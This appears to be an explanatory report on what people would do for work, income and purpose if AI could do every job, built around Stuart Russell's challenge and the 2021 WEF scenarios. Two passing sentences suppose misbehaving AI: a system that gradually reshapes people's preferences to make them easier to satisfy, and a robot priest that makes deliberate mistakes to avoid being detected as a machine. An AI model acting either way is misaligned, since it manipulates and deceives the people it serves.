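# Human work and purpose in a world with human-level general AI, and whether anyone has described a desirable one

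## What the question is and how an answer can be judged

Human-level general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do any task a person can do, at least as well. If it is built, machines could take over most or all of the work that people now do for a living. The question is what people would then do with their time, how they would pay for things, and whether they would be glad of the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has pressed economists and science fiction writers to describe a version of this world that people would want and whose economy would work. The existing answers are hard to compare, partly because they assume different kinds of machines and partly because "work" covers several things.

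### Human-level general AI and full automation

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) prefers the name "general-purpose AI" for systems that can quickly learn to do well at anything that people, or groups of people working together, can do well. Including groups is important because Russell pictures each person with an organisation of software agents and robots on call, able to build a bridge, cook dinner for a hundred guests or teach children to read. All the machines would draw on the same knowledge and differ only in their bodies, with legged robots for construction or surgery, wheeled ones for freight and quadcopters for aerial inspections.

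Many definitions leave out physical abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only that an AI match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a similar definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because "cognitive tasks" seem to exclude physical ones such as getting around. Russell has also used the narrower wording, in a podcast interview for the World Economic Forum where he spoke of tasks that people do "with their intellects". The difference is minor for most purposes, but it changes the answer to a question about jobs. If AI could do all desk work but could not fit a pipe or lift a patient, a great many people would still have jobs. This report addresses the harder question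 of what happens when machines can do the physical work as well.

Full automation is the condition in which machines can do every economically useful task, whether or not people still do some of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI experts, defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as the point when this is true of every occupation. The survey's definition requires machines to be cheaper than people, and Russell's does not. A robot that fits pipes as well as a plumber but costs ten times as much would meet Russell's definition but not the survey's, and the plumber would still have a job. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so we can't learn from either how many employers would switch to them.

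The surveys also exclude work that law or custom reserves for humans. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the usual example, serving on a jury. The exclusion is a minor clarification for forecasters, but it matters a good deal here because one of the main answers to Russell is a world in which people choose to reserve more and more work for one another.

Even experts seem to find a world without jobs harder to picture than a machine that can do anything. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, asked about the automation of both "every task" and "all occupations". The researchers expected the automation of all occupations much later, and their average forecast gave it a 50% chance only after 122 years. An occupation is not much more than a bundle of tasks, so the two forecasts should have been close. The gap between them should make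 readers wary of the dates, and perhaps also of their own first reaction to the idea of a world without jobs.

As of December 2026 no AI meets the full definition, though the best models are near it for work done at a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, under a definition that covers intellectual tasks on a computer but not physical work, dealing with people or most actual jobs. AI is still far from reliably producing finished professional work, but it is improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that in July 2026 the best model completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 2.5%.

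The research group Epoch AI has tried the same thing on its own staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had put the leading models of the time at 65% of that standard in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They explained that 65% is still a fail because a manager would send back every piece of work at that level, and a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model meets the standard, though, people start giving it the task. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Good scores on such tests would still not amount to full automation. Brand and Burnham (2026) point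 out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the test tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, which a whole profession is not.

Russell is asking about a world in which machines can do every job, and nobody claims that they can do so now. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, did say in September 2026 that AGI is already here, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. They may be right on a loose enough definition, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

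### Looms that weave by themselves

The idea of machines doing people's work is very old. In the *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle remarked that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He was discussing slavery, and much of the labour he had in mind was unpaid, so he had no reason to ask what the workers would live on afterwards. That question mattered to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, because they depended on their wages.

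In 1930, John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its modern name, "technological unemployment", by which he meant jobs lost because people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be a temporary problem on the way to an age of plenty and leisure.

For a long time most economists thought that even this was too gloomy. As Russell sums up their reasoning, a machine that does a job more cheaply makes society richer, the extra wealth raises demand for everything else, and the displaced workers move into jobs that machines cannot yet do. Russell replies that if each of us had an artificial twin who was more cheerful, more reliable and happy to work unpaid, he thinks none of us would keep our jobs.

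The older argument assumed that there would be jobs machines cannot do. The twins remove that assumption, since under full automation there are no such jobs, but they do not show that economists misread the past. Economists still disagree about whether people could earn a decent wage under full automation. Two centuries of workers finding new jobs cannot settle the question, because machines could not do every job during that time.

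### Four things a job supplies

When people say that a machine might take their job, they usually mean that they might lose their wage. A job provides at least three other things. It produces something useful for other people, such as customers, patients or pupils. It gives a person social standing and the company of colleagues. And it can give purpose, meaning aims that seem worth pursuing and where one's own effort makes a difference.

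People already often have some of these without the others. A pensioner has an income without a job. Someone looking after a parent with dementia does obviously useful work and may find great purpose in it, but earns nothing and can be very lonely. Many well-paid people suspect their work is of no use to anyone.

Full automation would separate them much further. By definition, it provides the useful output, since machines can weave the cloth and set the broken leg, but it does not by itself provide the other three. So a description of the future can make a convincing case for abundance and still leave out who gets an income and what would motivate people.

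The same division helps compare the two most often discussed policies. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. A job guarantee is a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it. The basic income replaces the wage and leaves people to find company and purpose for themselves. The job guarantee is meant to supply those as well, but with full automation a machine could do the guaranteed job better, and the person doing it would probably know that.

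### The assumption that the AI is safe

Russell is best known for warning that very capable machines might pursue goals their makers specified badly, and that people might lose control of them. The question here arises after that problem is solved. Towards the end of his essay, Russell supposes that researchers have built superintelligent AI that is provably beneficial. He asks whether we are then "home free" and answers, "Not necessarily".

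Every description of a good future with human-level general AI assumes, whether or not its author says so, that catastrophe has been avoided. A catastrophe could happen by accident or because somebody deploys a dangerous system on purpose. That risk is a separate question and may well be the more urgent one, and describing an attractive life after work does nothing to reduce it.

### Five tests for a description

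Russell asked the World Economic Forum what kind of world parents would want their children "to go into, to live in". This is a better test of an answer than whether the people in the imagined world are content, because a world shapes the wants of those who grow up in it, and they could be content with a bad one. Russell raises this as a problem for AI design, where a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. A parent choosing for a child has not been shaped by the imagined world, and so can dislike it even if everyone in it is content.

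"Would you want it?" is a vague standard, and people will answer it differently. It helps to split it into five narrower questions: would the described world's economy work, would everyone be assured a living, would people have things to do that matter, would they remain in control, and could we get there from today's world?

The test of whether a world works as an economy comes from Russell, who says that some science fiction worlds are attractive but "as economies, they don't hang together". An economist looking at the incentives sees that some people would stop doing what the story needs them to do and others would start doing something else, so the arrangement would not be stable. Capable robots remove part of this difficulty, since nobody has to be persuaded to clean the sewers, but some things remain scarce. Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively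 more expensive as other things get cheap. A story in which money has vanished and everyone lives wherever they like therefore fails this test, because two families may want the same house on the bay. The author needs a rule for who gets it, such as a price, a queue or a lottery, and has to work out how people would behave under that rule.

A high average income doesn't guarantee everyone a living. Russell calculates that bringing everyone in the world up to a respectable standard of living, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States, would require raising annual world output from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion. General-purpose AI might make that possible, but he also warns that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits. A description of a desirable world that covers only total output doesn't address that risk.

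A more appealing picture, in which people earn their living by looking after one another in work where being human is an advantage, can fail the same test. Russell has some sympathy with this view, but in the World Economic Forum interview he points out how badly some of this work pays. Executive coaches do well because they sell to rich people and corporations, but in his half-joking comparison a babysitter gets $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon gets $5,000. At anything like today's rates for childcare, many people in an economy of carers would be poor.

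The society in the animated film *WALL-E* passes the test of income but fails the test of purpose. Its humans live on a spaceship where machines feed, carry and entertain them. They have everything they need, but it wouldn't matter if any of them stopped what they were doing. Russell describes them as "enfeebled and infantilized" by the machine, and hardly any parent would choose this life for a child. The passengers are an easy case to judge because they barely try to do anything. It is harder to judge the life of someone who works hard at something, such as composing or research, that a machine could do better in a minute.

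The standard example for control is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, and a vast Machine supplies everything. They no longer understand how it works, so they cannot repair it when it breaks down. In Russell's reading, people who hand the management of their civilisation to machines lose the incentive to understand it or teach it to their children. He estimates that an unbroken chain of about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning has kept civilisation going so far.

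This can happen without any machine rebelling. Russell imagines well-meaning AI that recognizes the danger and limits its help so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and people might well choose systems that help a little more, and then a little more again. A world can also fail this test if the few who own the machines make all the decisions, even if its people are as vigorous as ever.

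The last test is whether people could get from today's world to the one described, and the economy of carers has trouble with this test too. Russell thinks it could work, but only on "a completely different science base". Surgeons can charge high fees because they know how to mend a leg. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to bring up a particular child or make another person's life go better, and he expects that shifting research and education in that direction would take a long time. It is also not easy, as he says, to retrain someone who has driven a truck for 25 years to look after the elderly, and some truck drivers would not want to. A description that begins with everyone already trained, willing and well paid leaves out how they would get there.

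## The challenge to describe such a world, and the 2021 attempt by 150 experts

Russell wants a description first because reaching any new kind of society would be slow. Schools would have to prepare children for a life they prepare nobody for now, and he often points out that Oxford took 125 years to accept geography as a degree subject. In The Diary Of A CEO's podcast interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (December 2025), he said "Tell me the destination," so that people can plan the transition. He has been asking since about 2019, and over that time his question has become harder and he has drawn a stronger conclusion from the lack of an answer.

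### Losing the reason to learn

Russell starts by supposing that machines do nearly everything people now call work. He illustrates what might follow with a scene from the television series *Humans*, in which robots do all the jobs. The parents of a clever teenage girl suggest that she go into medicine. She asks why she should bother, since she would need seven years to qualify and a robot needs seven seconds.

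If a whole generation reasoned like this girl, nobody would be left who understood how things worked. Until now people have had to teach their children, because books can store what a civilisation knows but, as Russell told the World Economic Forum, "the books can't run it for us". AI could store the knowledge and run things too. People would then have no practical need to understand medicine or farming, and much less pressure to teach them. Russell sees this decline in "The Machine Stops" and in *WALL-E*, and notes that education has no particular purpose on the passengers' ship in the film.

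Two works of fiction can show how such a decline might happen, but they are not evidence that it would. People also learn things for reasons other than a career. Steven Bartlett, who hosted the December 2025 interview, pointed out that people already run marathons and learn to cook complicated dishes they could order in. Russell agreed that there is real value in being able to do things. When Bartlett suggested that a lot of people would choose the *WALL-E* life anyway, Russell said only that some might. So he is warning that people would lose the career incentive to learn, which is a strong one, and he leaves open how far other incentives would make up for it.

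He also thinks that living a rich life in such a world would take at least as much education as people get now, and probably more, even though the usual reward for education would be gone.

Russell also criticizes today's jobs. He imagines a science fiction writer 10,000 years ago telling hunter-gatherers that their descendants will travel miles to a giant windowless box, do the same thing thousands of times, go home, and repeat this until they die. The hunter-gatherers would say that people would never accept such an awful future. Russell says many people now live this way, in offices and factories.

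### What Russell has asked for

In the 2025 interview, Russell asked for a description of a world in which AI can do "all forms of human work" and which you would want your children to live in. He said he had asked hundreds of AI researchers, economists, science fiction writers and futurists in several workshops, and that "no one has been able to describe that world", but added, "I'm not saying it's not possible." Later he said that nobody has a model of a functioning society where almost everyone does nothing of economic value, though he again allowed that there could be one.

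Russell reports an unsuccessful search, which is much weaker than a claim that no such world could exist. The report also rests on his own account of what people told him and his own judgment of whether their answers were good enough. He credits Singapore's government with having thought about what its people would do, but he sees the problem as more pressing for countries with large populations.

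Part of the difficulty may be storytelling. Russell says that utopias are notoriously hard to write about because nothing bad happens in them, so there is no plot. Writers usually begin with a utopia and then let it fall apart. If he is right, good worlds are scarce in fiction partly because novels need plots, so their scarcity is only weak evidence that such worlds are impossible.

The best-known candidate is the Culture, a civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks, where superintelligent machines find humans a bit boring but are devoted to helping them. Russell recommends the books but thinks most people in the Culture have nothing to do. On his reading, the only people with a purpose are the 0.001% who expand the civilisation's frontier, sometimes by fighting alien species, and everyone else is desperate to join them.

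Bartlett offered his own description, in which people would wake up, watch or take part in entertainment centred on other humans, go on retreats together and sit around talking. Russell thought it sounded a little like a cruise ship, perhaps one of the better ones with evening lectures on ancient civilisations. He had used the same image years before in an article with Charles-Edouard Bouée, an adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger. *The secret to designing a positive future with AI* warned that even optimistic economists foresee a world where everyone lives well but few people have a role that others value, so that human beings are "merely passengers".

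In 2022 he complained that the attractive worlds in science fiction would not work as economies. By 2025 he was saying that, as far as he knew, science fiction did not contain the world he was looking for, and he criticized the Culture for its lack of purpose without mentioning its economics. Anyone who wants to satisfy him has to answer both objections.

### Economists and novelists in one workshop

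The objection about economics explains the unusual guest list of the project Russell set up. In 2015, at his first Davos meeting, he went to a dinner that was officially about the new digital economy. One after another, distinguished economists, including several Nobel laureates, stood up and said they would rather discuss AI and technological unemployment, which they considered the biggest economic problem in the world. He was less impressed by their remedies, such as private unemployment insurance. He felt that economists don't really invent things and mostly suggest raising some tax or lowering some interest rate. Novelists invent whole worlds but rarely check whether the economic incentives in them make sense. He wanted to bring the two groups together to get "imagination tempered by real economic understanding".

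He took the idea to Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the World Economic Forum's work on AI, around 2019. The plan was to bring economists and science fiction writers together in person, but the pandemic moved the meetings online. Russell and Bouée, both members of the Forum's Global AI Council, launched the project, Positive AI Economic Futures, in April 2020. More than 150 people took part, among them the novelists Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, workshop participants discussed what a positive future with AI could look like, what economic arrangements it would need and what people would have to overcome to get there. The team then interviewed 14 leading economists. The XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit, organised a short film competition on the same theme.

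Russell and Bouée, the two organisers, assumed that AI would eventually do "the great majority" of what people now call work, including all routine physical and mental labour. This makes the question easier than the one Russell asked in 2025, because it leaves some jobs for people. Their description of a good answer also leaned towards a future with jobs. They wrote that in a desirable economy people would keep valuable and meaningful roles, inequality would be small and the planet's limits would be respected, and they gave full employment as an example of an outcome to aim for.

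Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind led the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures*, published in November 2021. In *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021), they showed that the matter deserved attention by citing a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at essentially every task within 45 years. Respondents to the same survey expected the automation of all occupations to take 122 years, a forecast that would have made the project look much less pressing.

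### The split over basic income

The participants could not agree whether people should still have jobs. Some thought people freed from work would explore, improve themselves, volunteer or do whatever else they found satisfying. They mostly supported a universal basic income, and they admitted that today's schools hardly prepare anyone to shape a life without economic constraints.

Others thought that traditional work might still be essential. They saw a basic income as "an admission of failure", because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. Machines would feed, house and entertain these people and otherwise leave them to themselves. Those who objected wanted people to earn a living from therapy, tutoring, coaching and other services that only humans can provide or that customers prefer to get from a human. Russell also favours this proposal.

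He has since adopted their complaint. In the 2025 interview he called basic income an admission of failure because it means that nobody could work out a system in which people have "any worth or any economic role". But one of his own examples shows that worth and an economic role are different things. He described talking to a woman who helps to run the hospice movement in England, where most of the people who sit with the dying are volunteers. They are unpaid and find the work extremely rewarding. Supporters of basic income could fairly cite those volunteers in its favor, since a basic income would let many more people do the same.

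Both camps wanted a drastic change in education and research, one so that people could live well without a job, and the other so that people could get good enough at helping each other to charge for their help.

### The six scenarios

The project answered the question with six scenarios. Catenacci (2022), a privacy and data ethics researcher, describes the obstacles to each in a summary of *Positive AI Economic Futures* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Innovator's *Positive AI Futures And How To Get There* describes the obstacles to four of them.

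| Scenario | What the future looks like | Suggested measures | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | The world economy is ten times larger, and people everywhere share the gains | A global tax regime, redistribution, better unemployment insurance | Human skills may lose so much value that a few billionaires own everything important; countries may not cooperate |
| Realigned companies | Large companies build AI that benefits humanity and do not hold excessive power | New forms of corporate ownership, updated antitrust policy | Digital markets tend to concentrate wealth and power in a few "superstar" firms |
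| Flexible labour markets | People move into professions that do not exist yet | Retraining later in life, stronger safety nets | The people most likely to lose their jobs are often the worst placed to get the new ones |
| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation and develops technology that raises demand for workers | Taxes on automation where necessary, rewards for technology that complements workers | Tax systems favour machines over labour; developers cannot easily tell early on whether a technology will help workers or replace them |
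| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the dangerous and boring tasks, and people do more enjoyable work with more human contact | Stronger unions, workers on company boards, limits on exploitation | AI could make jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People have less need to work and find well-being in unpaid activities | A basic income, perhaps with conditions such as education | Life may lose its meaning for some; meaningful activities may be unequally shared; people may stop wanting to learn |

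Of these, only "civic empowerment and human flourishing" describes a life in which most people could do without a job. Catenacci compares it to *Star Trek*, where everything is free and nobody needs money. But the most popular policy for getting there was a basic income, which would be useless once everything was free. Perhaps the payments would support people while prices fell, but even then land would still be scarce. The suggestion to make the payment depend on education at least responds to Russell's worry about learning, but a payment for studying begins to look like a wage.

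Flexible labour markets, human-centric AI and fulfilling jobs all keep people in work. The first depends on there being enough work for most people, which would stop being true under full automation. In human-centric AI, business leaders, computer scientists and policymakers choose to avoid full automation by developing a different kind of technology. This may be a sensible choice of what to build, but it doesn't describe how people would live with machines that can do everything.

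It is harder to tell whether "Fulfilling jobs" describes a world with human-level AI. If machines take over the dangerous and dull tasks and people keep the rest, automation has stopped partway. If machines could do everything, these jobs could survive only where customers insisted on a human being, as the critics of basic income hoped they would.

Shared economic prosperity and realigned companies are mainly about money and power, and either could be combined with almost any of the other scenarios. The tenfold growth in the shared prosperity scenario matches Russell's estimate of what it would take to give everyone in the world a respectable standard of living. The scenario also addresses the threat to wages, including the concern that human skills could lose their value. But one of its remedies, unemployment insurance, supports a minority out of the earnings of everyone else, so it would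 run out of contributors if nearly everyone lost their job.

So five of the six scenarios either keep people in work or leave open what they would do all day. The other comes closest to the world Russell now asks about, but it only reduces people's need to work without eliminating it.

### What Russell concludes

Russell and Susskind wrote that none of the scenarios is "unambiguously achievable or desirable" and that the visions often clash. For example, a government that expected people to move into new professions would build different schools from one that expected them to live without a profession. Each scenario also faces an obstacle that nobody has yet overcome.

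"Unambiguously desirable" is a very high standard, though, and few people would say today's economy meets it. A scenario can fall short of it and still be a world that many parents would accept for their children, so the 2021 verdict is milder than Russell's later remark that nobody has been able to describe such a world. The workshops did produce descriptions, but none that the participants could agree on, and most did not address the hardest version of the question.

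At the time, Russell and Susskind thought people had not agreed on a future to aim for partly because they hardly ever discussed what would be desirable. They called for more debate, research and work on policy, but did not ask anyone to stop building human-level AI. They warned in the report that without this debate and work, people could find themselves "adrift without a compass" when the technology arrived.

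Russell went further in a speech at a meeting of the Forum's Global Future Councils in Dubai. He asked whether people can coexist with machines that can do everything they can, even if researchers fix all the safety problems. He wanted to hear about a future with both this technology and a vibrant, forward-thinking civilisation. If you can't describe that future, he said, you have to ask "why are we going there?" The news site Zawya reported this question as a statement that people should not go there if they cannot envision coexistence. Russell did plainly mean it as a reason to hold back.

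In December 2025, Bartlett asked Russell whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI. Russell said he would press one that stopped it for 50 years, and would want people to spend the time working out how to make AI safe and how to organise societies so that people flourish alongside it. He does not want anything resembling AGI until there are "completely solid answers to both of those questions". He was much less sure about stopping for ever. He first answered "Not yet", and when Bartlett told him he would never get another chance, he said he would probably press the button. His reason was the difficulty of getting the United States to regulate AI for safety, and he did not mention the missing description.

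Russell also considers the possibility that no good description exists because people cannot flourish alongside superintelligent machines, even ones designed perfectly to serve human interests. He thinks such machines would then withdraw, because that would be best for people, much as parents at some point tell a child to tie their own shoelaces. They might stay available for emergencies, such as an asteroid on course to hit the Earth.

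## The view that people will keep working for one another

Russell and the workshop participants who disliked basic income put their hopes in interpersonal services, meaning work whose value depends partly on a person doing it. Full automation does not rule out such work. Even if a machine could sing every note of a recital better than the soloist, part of the audience would still come to hear a person sing.

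### Knowing what it is like

Russell thinks humans have an advantage in what he calls interpersonal professions, because people have the same kind of nervous system and can use their own reactions as a guide to other people's. If you have ever hit your thumb with a hammer, he told the World Economic Forum, you know how it feels when someone else does it, without studying neuroscience. The same goes for losing a parent or being jilted by the love of your life.

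In McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, James Manyika challenged Russell on this point, saying that machines could mimic empathy. Russell replied that they wouldn't know what an experience is like, and that this knowledge affects how a person responds. A poet, for example, can reread a draft and sense how it will feel to a reader. Manyika then mentioned that some people expect automated systems to show empathy much better than humans do. Russell answered that part of what he values is "that you actually care, not that you appear to care".

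The second reply is stronger because it is about what the customer is buying. Improving the machine's manner cannot refute it, although customers could stop caring about the difference between a person and a machine. The first reply implies that people will do this work better, but human-level AI by definition does any task at least as well as a person, whether or not it feels anything.

Russell told Manyika that people have put trillions of dollars into the science and engineering of the mobile phone. He wants a comparable effort for a new science of care, which he hopes will make caring better paid. This research would probably produce better carers and happier children, but it might not raise wages. Under full automation, machines would have the same knowledge, and carers would share their remaining advantage, being human, with eight billion other people.

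### Priests, judges and lawmakers

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people give to humans only because they are human, even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. The reasons for this preference could be religious or ethical rather than nostalgic. A congregation may believe that only a person can give a blessing, and a defendant may feel that only a fellow citizen has the right to send him to prison.

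Three things have to be true for these jobs to last. Customers must be able to tell a human from a machine, but a robot priest might play the part perfectly, or make small deliberate mistakes to avoid detection. Customers must also keep preferring the human when the machine has the better record. Korinek and Juelfs think it may seem "brutish" to insist on human judges if artificial ones are more accurate and more humane, or on human drivers if they kill far more people than automated ones. And customers need enough money to pay for human services.

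Even then, there may be too few such jobs. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that still needs someone to switch on the machines every morning. Human labour is essential, but one worker is enough, and competition from all the others drives wages below the cost of staying alive.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, expects people to lose even the protected jobs. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast he called human control of judging and lawmaking "transitional". He thinks that once AI can run a political system much more efficiently than people can, countries that let it do so will probably outcompete the others. If so, people would lose some well-paid jobs and also a large part of their control over their own society.

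### What buyers pay for a human hand

Judges and priests make up a tiny part of any workforce. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that people will keep working for one another in a much broader range of jobs than these. He starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and people spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

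Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap and shrink their share of spending, as tractors did with food. Spending would then shift to what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what people pay for. Rich households already spend this way. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

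Demand for human services might still level off, as demand for food did. Imas thinks this will happen slowly because people want things more when others want them and can't have them, and there will always be others to compare themselves with. He and Kristof Madarasz tested the effect of exclusion by telling buyers that a random group of people would be unable to get a product. Buyers' willingness to pay roughly doubled, even though the product was the same and they were anonymous.

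Imas ran another experiment with Graelin Mandel, this time comparing human-made and AI-made work, in which people bid for art prints. Bids for human-made prints were 44% higher when there was one copy rather than many, compared with 21% higher for AI-made prints. Imas takes this to mean that buyers see anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible. On Patel's podcast he said that the price of the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. A nurse or a private tutor attends to one person at a time, which is more like the single print. But Imas admits that economists don't have the data to say which jobs people would pay extra to keep human.

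In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for the same preference in a small market and did not find it. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed competing games on its own. In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the participants' games. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators also lost to the AI, even though it worked from a single prompt and could not test its games.

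The AI's games could have drawn higher prices just because they were better. But if people value a game more when a human designed it, the AI's lead should have been smaller among buyers who saw labels saying who had designed each game. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers without labels could not tell the two kinds of game apart, so the labels gave people new information. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money made no difference either.

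A game that people play for a minute is very different from a child's teacher. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether their result extends to music and books, where a few stars dominate, and they acknowledge that buyers might care more about a designer they knew. Imas could add that the labels did not present any game as one of a kind. Still, the result is bad news for ordinary creative workers who hope that a "made by humans" label will protect them.

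Emotional support should be much safer work for humans, since Russell's case rests on knowing what an experience is like. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked nearly 2,000 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. In each of three experiments, between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, they expected more emotional support from the human, as Russell would predict, but also more judgment.

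In two of the experiments, people then had a five-minute text chat with a human or AI partner picked at random. On most measures, only people who had asked for an AI and got one rated it above the human listeners. But 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one in future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations were personal.

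The human listeners in the short chats were strangers, not therapists or friends, and people were keener to talk to "a human" when the question didn't specify a stranger. Even so, the preference for human company seems to be partly a habit, and a month is enough to change it. Imas suggested on the podcast that evolution may protect this preference, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Such selection would take many generations.

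People don't want to hand everything over to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks, from finding recipes to support in emotional distress. Participants were less willing to hand over tasks in mental health, physical health and professional work, and those who feared that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. In their written answers, they were often happy for AI to do much of the work as long as a human stayed involved or had the final say. Much of this reluctance is a wish to stay in charge of one's own life, which does not create jobs for other people.

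### A tenth of a much larger economy

If the preference for humans does last, it need not be very strong to keep wages up. Suppose output today is 100 and workers get 60 of it, which is roughly their actual share. Machines then raise output to 1,000, and people spend a tenth of it on services from other humans. Wages now total 100. The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, has dropped from 60% to 10%, but workers earn two-thirds more than before. Imas similarly says that the labour share may well shrink while human services remain a substantial part of the economy.

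The example assumes that all the money spent on human services reaches the people who provide them, with nothing going to rent, equipment or an employer's profit. It also assumes that there are no more workers than before and that their wages still buy as much of what they need, including housing. Finally, it assumes that people spend everything the economy produces. If the owners of machines put half of output into building more machines, only 500 is left to spend. A tenth of that is 50, less than the 60 workers started with. Patel points out that very rich people already behave a bit like this. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but he keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for more data centres.

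The most doubtful assumption is the one-tenth share going to human services. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in 1400 who asks what people will buy once everything is cheap. The economist knows about horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. People can use only so many horses and yurts, so he concludes that they will spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible. If AI keeps inventing new things that people want, the share going to human services could shrink, and in the earlier example workers are worse off once it drops below 6%.

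Imas replies that traditional craftsmen lost out to factories when most households were still too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that human services include far more than the work of performers. Neither of them claims to know how it will turn out, and economists' models of wages under full automation don't settle the question either.

Imas borrows his picture of daily life in such an economy from the writer Saffron Huang. In it, goods are cheap, most spending goes on services led by humans, and everyone expects what are luxuries today. In July 2026, Séb Krier, whom Imas also credits for ideas, sketched a working life in which people do paid work for only part of the year. This is compatible with the numbers above, because if everyone worked half as much and customers spent the same total on human services, hourly pay would double and annual pay would stay the same.

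People in some trades already arrange to take August off, and many parents would probably like this life for a child. She would have a skill, people who relied on her for it, and months to herself every year. But the arrangement might be hard to sustain, because a tutor who worked all year could take pupils from one who took every spring off. People would probably need a law or a strong custom to protect the time off, as they do now for weekends and holidays.

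### Who would be serving whom

Billions of people could find enough time to look after one another, but they would also need food, housing and medicine from the machines. Money would therefore keep flowing out of the human economy to the machines' owners, and it would have to come back. In the example, workers earn 100 and owners receive 900. If both groups spend a tenth of their income on human services, workers pay each other 10 and owners pay them 90.

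Nine-tenths of all wages would then come from the owners. This would hardly matter if everyone owned a share of the machines, because the owners and the workers would be the same people. If a few thousand families owned them, most paid work would consist of pleasing those families. Distance adds to the problem, because a nurse in Dhaka can't look after a patient in Zurich without moving there. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, and he is more worried about countries that depend on making goods for other countries.

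Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* compares this kind of life to the royal courts of Versailles and St Petersburg. In the memoirs of Saint-Simon and Catherine the Great, even some of the most privileged people in Europe could get ahead only through personal politics, and they spent their days gossiping about who was speaking to whom and who might take offence.

"Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, gives a modern version in which people rate one another after every encounter and need a high score to get a good home. Willemyns argues in *At least you're likable* that if Imas is right, people need to think through what goes wrong in that world. But Willemyns also notes that everyone in "Nosedive" competes on a single ranking, which an economy of human services need not have. For example, a stern violin teacher and a gentle one can each find pupils who suit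 them.

Whether workers can afford to turn a customer away probably matters most. A carer without a secure income, for example, may have to stay with an employer who humiliates her. Korinek and Juelfs expect generous benefits to help, because people who don't need a job can hold out for better pay and conditions. The critics of basic income may therefore need something like it themselves.

### Slow change outside the laboratory

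Work might also survive even if nobody prefers humans to do it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the ICML machine learning conference in Seoul, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, not even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He compares AI with electricity, a powerful technology whose economic effects depended on much more than the original discovery. Downes (2026), who writes about education, sums up the reason as bottlenecks in decisions, testing, evaluation and other things that people have to do outside the lab.

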